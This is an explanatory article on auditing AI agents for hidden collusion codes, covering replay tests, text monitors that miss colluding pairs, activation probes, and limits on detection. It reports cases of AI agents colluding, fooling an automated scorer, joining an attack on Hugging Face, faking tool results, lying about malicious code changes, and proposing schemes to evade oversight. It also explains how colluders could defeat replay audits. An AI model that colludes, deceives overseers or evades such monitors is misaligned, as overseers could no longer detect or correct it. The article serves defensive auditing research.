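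The auditor takes the prompt that B received in a particular hour, including A's message, and has a fresh copy of B's model answer it several times. The auditor then changes only A's message, replacing it with a paraphrase, and collects more answers. The outsider is another copy of the model with the same role and public history as B, but without B's private instruction, memory or notes. The auditor can do all of this without restarting the market.

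Denamganaï sorted the answers according to whether the seller lowered, held, raised or withdrew its price, and compared them using total variation distance. This is half the sum of the differences between the shares in each category, so 0 means the two sets of answers are distributed identically and 1 means they have no category in common. For example, if B lowers its price in all five answers to the original message, but lowers it in only one of five answers to the paraphrase and holds it in the other four, the distance is 0.8. The test score is B's average distance minus the outsider's.

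Small samples produce some distance even if the wording has no effect. A seller that tosses a coin between holding and lowering would show an average distance of about 0.25 between two sets of five answers to the same message. Denamganaï therefore collected a second set of answers to each original message, measured the distance between the two sets, and subtracted it. Otherwise, B could appear to be reading a code just because its behaviour was more random than the outsider's.

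### Five kinds of market

Denamganaï ran ten markets under each of five conditions and replayed 40 hours from each. In the fifth condition, the sellers used the S and L code while A also stated in plain words an intention that sometimes agreed with the letter and sometimes contradicted it. The table shows these two cases separately. It also gives the results of a monitor, Claude Haiku 5.5, which read the messages and classified each market as collusive or not.

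| Market | Partner-outsider gap (95% interval) | Flagged after reading A's messages | Flagged after reading all sellers' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
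| Code, words agree with letter | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, words contradict letter | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large whenever the pair had a code, even if B didn't follow it very reliably, and close to zero otherwise. When A's words contradicted the letter, B followed the letter in only 25 of 44 hours, but the gap was still 0.53.

The monitor failed in both roles. When it read only A's messages, it never reported collusion. It could not have distinguished neutral messages from the plain code, because A's remarks came from the same script in both. Its failure to report collusion when A openly announced its pricing plans is more informative. When the monitor read every seller's messages, it flagged nine of the ten markets that had no collusion, because the other sellers chatted about minimum prices. It never identified A and B as the colluding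 pair.

The outsider raised its price in 89% of its answers to the original messages, which left it little room to react, and it may have been ignoring the messages altogether. Denamganaï checked this in the markets where A stated its intention openly. The outsider's answers there did depend on what A said, but only slightly, with a score of 0.05 and an interval that barely excluded zero. Sorting the answers by comparing each price with that agent's own usual price showed a clearer reaction of 0.14. The gap for the plain code was 0.64 with that method, so the main result doesn't depend on how the outsider normally sets its price.

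### The paraphrase has to break the code

The replay test would miss a code if the paraphrase kept the feature that carries it. In Denamganaï's experiment, the paraphrase changed A's opening letter in 236 of 240 cases, but the researcher knew which feature had to change, and an auditor normally wouldn't know that.

Paraphrasing can easily leave a code intact or change the meaning of the text, as an experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows. They trained models to hide a loan applicant's nationality in a summary using six different codes, one of which capitalised the headings only for English applicants. After a cautious paraphraser rewrote the summaries, a model trained on the heading code could still decode every one. A more aggressive paraphraser reduced this to 61%, but damaged the content of about 16% of the summaries it rewrote across all six codes. In one, it changed "annual expenses"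 to "monthly expenditures" but kept the same figure, which overstated the expenses twelvefold.

Mistakes like this could also change B's price when there is no code. The outsider helps the auditor spot such cases because it reads the same faulty paraphrase and should react too. The auditor can also try several paraphrases of each message. If B changes its price after every paraphrase and the outsider never does, a single bad paraphrase is unlikely to be the cause.

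### Codes that the replay test misses

The test can't detect a code in the meaning of a message, because a faithful paraphrase preserves that meaning. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, one code presented the same facts favourably for one nationality and unfavourably for the other, and it survived both paraphrasers completely. They report that the steganographic gap can detect all six codes, including this one, because it doesn't depend on rewording the message.

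Denamganaï's procedure also changes only the latest message. If B is still following an instruction that A sent three hours earlier, rewording the latest message will not change B's behaviour. The test would also miss a convention stored in the parameters that B and the outsider share, because the outsider is a copy of B's model.

Colluders who expect the test may be able to defeat it. Schroeder de Witt argues that agents could authenticate their messages, for example by including a pattern that only someone with their key can produce. An overseer could then no longer pose as A and send B a false instruction. Denamganaï accepts that authentication would also defeat the replay test, which seems too pessimistic. Suppose B obeys a genuine "lower" and ignores any message without the right pattern. A paraphrase would destroy the pattern, so B would stop lowering its price, and the auditor would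 see the change. To escape detection, B would have to notice that even the original message was part of a replay, perhaps by asking A for a live response or checking a clock before acting.

The test correctly found no code in the markets with a joint bonus and neutral messages. An auditor has to look at the agents' decisions to detect collusion without a code.

### Judging agents by the outcome

Colosseum, a framework that Nakamura and colleagues published in 2026, audits groups of agents that are supposed to cooperate for signs of collusion. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, it measures collusion through regret, which in decision theory is the difference between the result someone got and the best result available.

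For example, five agents might divide up jobs that would earn the group 100 points if allocated well. If two of the agents keep the easiest jobs for themselves and the group earns only 80, the regret is 20 points. That shortfall could reveal favouritism even if the two agents never exchanged a message. But regret alone doesn't show why the result was poor. Five honest agents who misunderstood the jobs might also earn 80, so the auditor would want to know whether the loss consistently benefited the same pair.

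Measuring regret also requires knowing what a good result would have been. This is feasible in a designed task but harder in a real market, where the auditor may not know what price honest sellers would have charged. Colosseum is therefore most useful for testing agents before deployment. An auditor looking for hidden messages can treat high regret as a reason to examine a pair of agents more closely, for instance by replaying their messages.

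### Looking inside the receiver

An operator with access to the models can also look for collusion in their activations. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* introduced NARCBench, a benchmark for this. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that turn a model's activations into a score, to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones in simulated committee discussions covering 50 scenarios in 17 fields. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews, and to a game of blackjack.

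In the blackjack game, one agent counts cards and uses ordinary table talk to tell a teammate when the remaining cards favour the player, so the teammate can bet more. The agents invent a new code before each game, according to *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Oxford Engineering's own account of the work.

The auditor doesn't know which agents might be colluding, so they have to combine the probe scores. Five agents can form 26 groups of two or more. One approach calculates a likelihood ratio for each group and keeps the highest, while another averages the ratios. Keeping the highest should work well if two agents stand out clearly, and averaging may do better if several groups look slightly suspicious. No method performed best on every task, and the researchers know of no proof that a universally best one exists.

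In the blackjack game, the best method had an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four open-weight models. These figures slightly overstate what an auditor could achieve, because the best method differed between tasks and models, and an auditor would have to choose one in advance. Language models reading the table talk did far worse. After seeing examples from the committee task, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 colluding games. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to look for suspicious behaviour, it flagged every game, including the honest ones.

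The probes worked less well when agents began colluding without instructions in environments built by other researchers. This matters because the transcripts contained little evidence of the collusion. In one of these environments, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

Probes need fairly little compute, but they require access to the models' activations. Developers have this access for their own models, and so does anyone running an open-weight model. A company that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't.

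### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

In the main NARCBench tests, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was. The probes could therefore have reached their near-perfect scores by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent decided to follow it.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe built like NARCBench's couldn't distinguish these agents from colluders (AUC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a detector that flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the agents that refused.

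They then trained a probe with the refusing agents among its innocent examples. This probe separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and private messages from the context. The probe had mostly been detecting the added sentence in which an agent declined to collude.

They also found that NARCBench scored each discussion after the committee had voted. A simple rule that flagged votes for the colluders' preferred option had an AUC of 0.99 at that point, but it detected nothing before the vote, when an operator would need the warning to stop a bad decision.

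The comparison with text monitors can also be unfair. In 57% of the collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the preferred option before the vote, so a text monitor had little to find. The best one Mohsin and Rahman could build caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

Two of their other experiments are more encouraging for probes. In one, they gave agents identical prompts and let each choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices distinguished the agents that joined from those that refused with an AUC of 0.73, even after the researchers removed the instruction. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 45% of attempts. In the other, they trained the goal of colluding into the agents' parameters, so no prompt mentioned it. Their probes recognised these agents with an AUC of 0.995, in messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the preferred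 option. Mohsin and Rahman acknowledge that the probes may have been detecting some other trace of the training.

An operator who can record activations can usually read the agents' prompts too, so a probe that detects an instruction to collude adds little. A probe that detects a goal in the parameters would be much more useful, because no prompt would reveal that goal. But neither experiment shows that a probe can find a hidden message, since the colluders had a private channel and didn't need a code in public. The blackjack game is a better test of that, but Mohsin and Rahman's benchmark doesn't include it. Nobody yet knows how much of the blackjack result would remain if some of the honest players had also received the card-counting instruction and refused it.

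### Testing whether a model could hide its reasoning

An auditor may also want to know what a model could hide before it has hidden anything. On 4 December 2026, Shiromani and co-authors, in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, proposed looking for this ability through transfer learning, in which training on one task changes performance on another. They were concerned that a model able to reason in code would undermine monitoring of its written reasoning. *NEST* had found in February 2026 that the leading models of the time could manage only the simplest hidden reasoning, such as spelling out a message in first letters, and only in toy counting tasks. It concluded that agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography, but recommended repeating the tests as models improved. A test of ability can help an auditor judge how seriously to take the risk,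 but it can't show whether a particular transcript contains a code. Hiding one's own reasoning is also a different skill from agreeing on a code with another agent.

### Do these tests escape the theoretical limits?

The limits on detection apply to anyone who has only the text. Denamganaï derives one such limit from the KL divergence between coded and innocent messages. If the divergence is at most ε nats, no monitor that scores single messages can have an AUC above ½ + √(ε/2). For a divergence of 0.01 nats, the maximum AUC is 0.57.

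This limit doesn't apply to B's reaction, because the reaction depends on the key as well as the text. The replay test and the steganographic gap give the auditor something besides the text to observe, so they don't contradict the theorems. Anwar and colleagues state that their framework reduces to the older theory if the auditor only wants to know whether a text is coded.

Counting can't catch a code that the pair uses only once. With replays, the auditor can take a single suspicious message and collect a hundred answers to the original and a hundred to various paraphrases. If B lowers its price 95 times with the original wording and 10 times with the paraphrases, while the outsider's answers don't change with the wording, the auditor has strong evidence of a code. An auditor who replays many messages still has to correct for the number of tests.

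Replay works because the logged prompt contains whatever B needs to decode the message, so the auditor can use the key without finding or understanding it. In Denamganaï's markets, the auditor could have read B's notes instead. Replay is more valuable when the key is a long shared history that nobody can interpret, as with the pairs in the guessing games that Dineen and colleagues studied. It doesn't help an auditor who has no access to the receiver, such as a procurement platform whose suppliers run their own agents.

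The auditor also has to see a hidden message's effects, and Schroeder de Witt points out that this helps only if they appear in time to prevent harm. Suppose a tampered assistant secretly tells an agent in the cloud about a patient's diagnosis. The second agent can store the diagnosis, work normally and pass it to someone outside the system a month later. Replaying the message would show no change in how the agent does its job. The steganographic gap might still reveal the leak if the auditor asked the agent directly whether the patient had the disease.

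But the agent could pretend not to know. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly, because an agent that ignored the message completely would look suspicious. To match the Sentinel's performance, it would need to know how well the Sentinel did. They suggest keeping the Sentinel's identity secret or using several Sentinels. That may work when the Sentinel is a different model. If the Sentinel is a copy of the receiver, pretending is easier, because the receiver only has to answer as it would have without the key.

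## What have audits of real agent conversations found?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found each other on an unsanctioned message board. They were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they began working together to fool the automated scorer. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

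OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the logs, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In August 2026 they published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It includes the first message on the main board, "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The message is mostly abbreviated English, though it looks like ciphertext. The agent was asking for ideas because it was stuck on a software bug whose output no other part of the program used, or "consumed".

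The agents consistently began their messages with "zz", which would have immediately alarmed an auditor counting opening letters. But METR believes they did it because their usual tool for reading the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put anything starting with "zz" at the top.

### Reading the message board

The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the board, with about 63,000 messages and the fragments of about 6,000 files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They could trace almost any message to its sender and read what the sender had been thinking about, so they were well placed to run a known-plaintext test.

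The reasoning explained much of the jargon. An agent called itself "poisoned", for example, if it had seen an answer in a way it expected the scorer to punish. But the researchers still mistook PHASEONE for a stage in some large project at first, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They never found out what one agent meant by a phrase about binding "the forge".

Other posts were encoded, though not secretly. The agents split files into fragments and generally wrote them in base64, a standard way of turning any file into ordinary characters. Base64 has no key, so anyone can decode it. The researchers identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them. At least 1,154 of the rest were corrupted or incomplete. They inspected far fewer files than they decoded, so they could easily have missed a message hidden inside one.

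Some agents also began to sign their messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. A digital signature looks random, but it only shows who wrote a message and leaves the text readable. In principle, a sender could hide data in its signatures by departing from the standard procedure. It could make several valid signatures for the same message and post one that ended in the bit it wanted to send. Nothing in METR's account suggests that any agent did this.

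METR did not report finding a hidden code, but none of the seven questions it had agreed to answer was about one. The closest was whether the agents had tried to conceal their actions. AI-run searches of the transcripts found frequent reasoning about how to get past automated checks, but only rare and weak signs of wanting to evade people. Some agents did disguise their work with plain lies. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as "isolated diagnostics".

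### What the investigators couldn't test

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. METR found that its AI analysts made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about, and might have lied without anyone noticing. If Sol's parameters contained a private convention for hiding messages, these analysts would have been in a good position to understand it, but they might not have reported it.

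The other 95% or so were instances of a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators couldn't generate new messages from it for comparison or run a replay test. They could still have counted features of the text and compared them with the senders' reasoning.

METR estimates that its logs cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and a small amount of communication took place elsewhere. In at least 96 transcripts, agents faked the results of some tool calls. The fakes METR noticed were small, obvious tests.

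Agents often seemed to understand messages that gave a human reader too little context, which is relevant to the idea that copies of a model share a ready-made codebook. METR suggests this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. METR didn't measure the effect, and the agents could also have picked up context from the rest of the board.

### Cold hands and ledgers

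Emergence AI builds simulated towns where groups of agents live together for days or weeks. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergence World* that short tests miss how agents change over such periods. In September 2026, the company reported on the expressions that agents had developed in eight of these towns.

Some newspapers presented the result as a secret language. *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reported that up to half of the messages in some worlds were indecipherable, and its headline stated that the agents had wanted to shut humans out. Euronews ran a similar headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

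*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes one agent's strange description of "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026), by a researcher who has studied for twenty years how groups come to share words, helps make the meaning fairly clear. In one town, "cold hands" meant independent reviewers, so the description presumably means that three reviewers had read the paper and that it became more honest after each review. In another town, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you.

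Baronchelli argues that nobody has shown these agents inventing a whole new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. One agent would introduce a phrase, others would adopt it, and soon they would stop explaining it, as colleagues do in an office. Some messages were only compressed, but others used technical terms that didn't clearly refer to anything, and these may be indecipherable because they have no definite meaning.

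A larger study also favours the ordinary explanation. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli et al., 2026) tracked the names that agents coined in about 2.56 million messages from simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Few names caught on, but shorter ones did better in the towns and on the social network. The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. One would expect this if agents were trying to save effort, whereas a pair that wanted a secret code would have no reason to spread it through the town.

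Less reassuringly, the agents in one simulated town coined a burst of new names after trying to write outside their simulation. People also coin names when they start a new project, so this isn't evidence of a code, but it suggests that an auditor could treat a sudden increase in jargon as a reason to check what the agents are doing.

Downes also mentions that agents used less slang when different models shared an environment. That fits the idea that copies of one model converge more easily on the same expressions, but this would be true whether the expressions were jargon or a code.

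### Languages proposed in public

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) describes an agent there proposing to replace English with a terse protocol, arguing that English is wordy and ambiguous and takes a lot of compute to process. Other agents took up the idea within a few exchanges. The paper calls this "language encryption", which is misleading, because the paper itself attributes the change to efficiency and the agents discussed the protocol in public.

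Some proposals on Moltbook did aim at secrecy. In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Beltoft, Brach and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to select about 6,000 posts, then used a language model to narrow them down to 518. They classified 166 of these as attempts to save tokens and 59 as attempts to evade oversight. When they read selected cases by hand, they found elaborate schemes, including ways to embed hidden messages in ordinary language.

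This is closer to a real hidden code than anything in METR's account or the reports on Emergence's towns. But a post that proposes a code isn't evidence that anyone used it. Other language models could learn each language just from its description, so an auditor who had seen the post could learn it too, unless the users added a private key. Beltoft and colleagues also couldn't tell how spontaneous the ideas were, because an agent's owner might have suggested some of them.

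### Odd words in a model's reasoning

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers", "illusions" and "overshadow" where they made little sense. The words appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in messages to another agent. It is disputed whether they had acquired private meanings that helped the model think, or were a harmless side effect of training that rewarded correct answers but not readable reasoning.

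The blog post *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes Anthropic's account of a similar finding, from an automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts from a model's training. In a few kinds of task, the model's reasoning drifted into invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long runs. It typically switched to a clearer style shortly before using a tool or answering a person. Training may have kept the writing clear only where something depended on clarity. The review doesn't show that the strange passages encoded anything.

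Counting the odd words won't settle the dispute, since they would be unusually common under either explanation. A better test would be to delete them partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If its answers were just as accurate, the words probably contributed little. If accuracy fell, the auditor could replace the words with plain English and see whether it recovered. If it did, the words were jargon that people could translate. If no translation worked, a code would be more plausible, although the unfamiliar wording of the replacements might also have distracted the model. The test in which a copy of Claude learned almost as well from paraphrased reasoning favours the harmless explanation, but it involved a different model.

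### Testing "the ledger remembers"

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether "the ledger remembers" was only a warning about past actions or also carried a private message. The auditor could count how often the phrase appeared and would find it far more common in that town than in fresh output from the same model. This would establish that the town had a habit of using the phrase, but not whether the phrase carried a private message. The auditor has no messages from a town with the same history that are certified free of private messages, so there is no suitable baseline for comparison.

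A known-plaintext test would be more informative. In an invented example, 30 messages about a proposal come from agents whose private notes show that they will vote against it, and 30 come from agents who will vote for it. The phrase appears in 21 of the opponents' messages and 9 of the supporters', a difference with a chi-square p-value of about 0.002. But opponents have an honest reason to warn people that their actions will count against them, so the auditor should look only at messages that openly criticise the proposal. If critics who will vote for the proposal use the phrase as often as critics who will vote against it, the phrase's public meaning probably explains the original difference.

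The auditor could also replace the phrase with "your past actions will count against you" and replay the message. An agent that treated the original phrase as jargon should react the same way to both versions. If only one agent in the town reacted differently, it may have read another meaning into the original phrase.

An outsider who has never seen the town's earlier messages won't understand its slang, so the receiver will get more out of a message than the outsider will, even if nobody is hiding anything. The auditor should therefore test copies of the receiver's model with different amounts of background.

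| What the reader has | Ordinary jargon | Code that relies on a private key |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | Often unclear | Hidden meaning unreadable |
| The message and the town's public history | Mostly clear | Hidden meaning unreadable |
| The public history and the receiver's private notes | Clear | Readable if the notes contain the key |

If the public history makes the message clear, and nothing else in the receiver's behaviour needs explaining, the auditor can reasonably treat the phrase as jargon. This test would miss two agents that had given the phrase a second meaning in public view, perhaps through a long series of coincidences that only they had reason to notice. Replaying messages to those two agents might reveal the second meaning.

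If several copies of the model with the full conversation history interpret a message in unrelated ways, and deleting the message doesn't change what the receiver does, it may not mean anything.

To do all this, an outsider would need the complete messages in order, the agents' private notes, and the exact models and settings, with permission to run them. The few phrases that newspapers quoted are not enough for any of the tests. More runs would also help, because Emergence ran each world only once. New runs probably wouldn't produce the same phrase, since Baronchelli and co-authors found that separate populations settle on different conventions. But the runs would show how often honest agents develop phrases that look just as suspicious.

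### What finding no code would prove

If an auditor tested a random sample of 100 messages from OpenAI's unsanctioned board and found no code, the auditor could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of all the messages were coded. That would still allow nearly 1,900 coded messages. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the auditor would have to find no code in about 30,000 randomly chosen messages. These figures assume a perfect test, and a real one would miss some codes.

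The known cases are also a biased sample. Journalists and linguists noticed the phrases from Emergence's towns because they were strange, but a well-hidden message would look ordinary. Even if every strange phrase turns out to be jargon, that is weak evidence about how many ordinary sentences contain codes.

The message board provides some evidence about what agents do by default. More than a thousand agents had several days and a strong incentive to cooperate, and they mostly wrote abbreviated English that people could learn to read. That counts against the idea that agents drift into secret codes whenever they work together. But these agents mainly worried that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for evidence of cheating, and they seldom considered human readers. Agents that expected a person to read their messages might have written differently. When impersonation became a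 problem, they had a working system of digital signatures within about an hour, so they may have been able to encrypt their messages but seen no need for secrecy.
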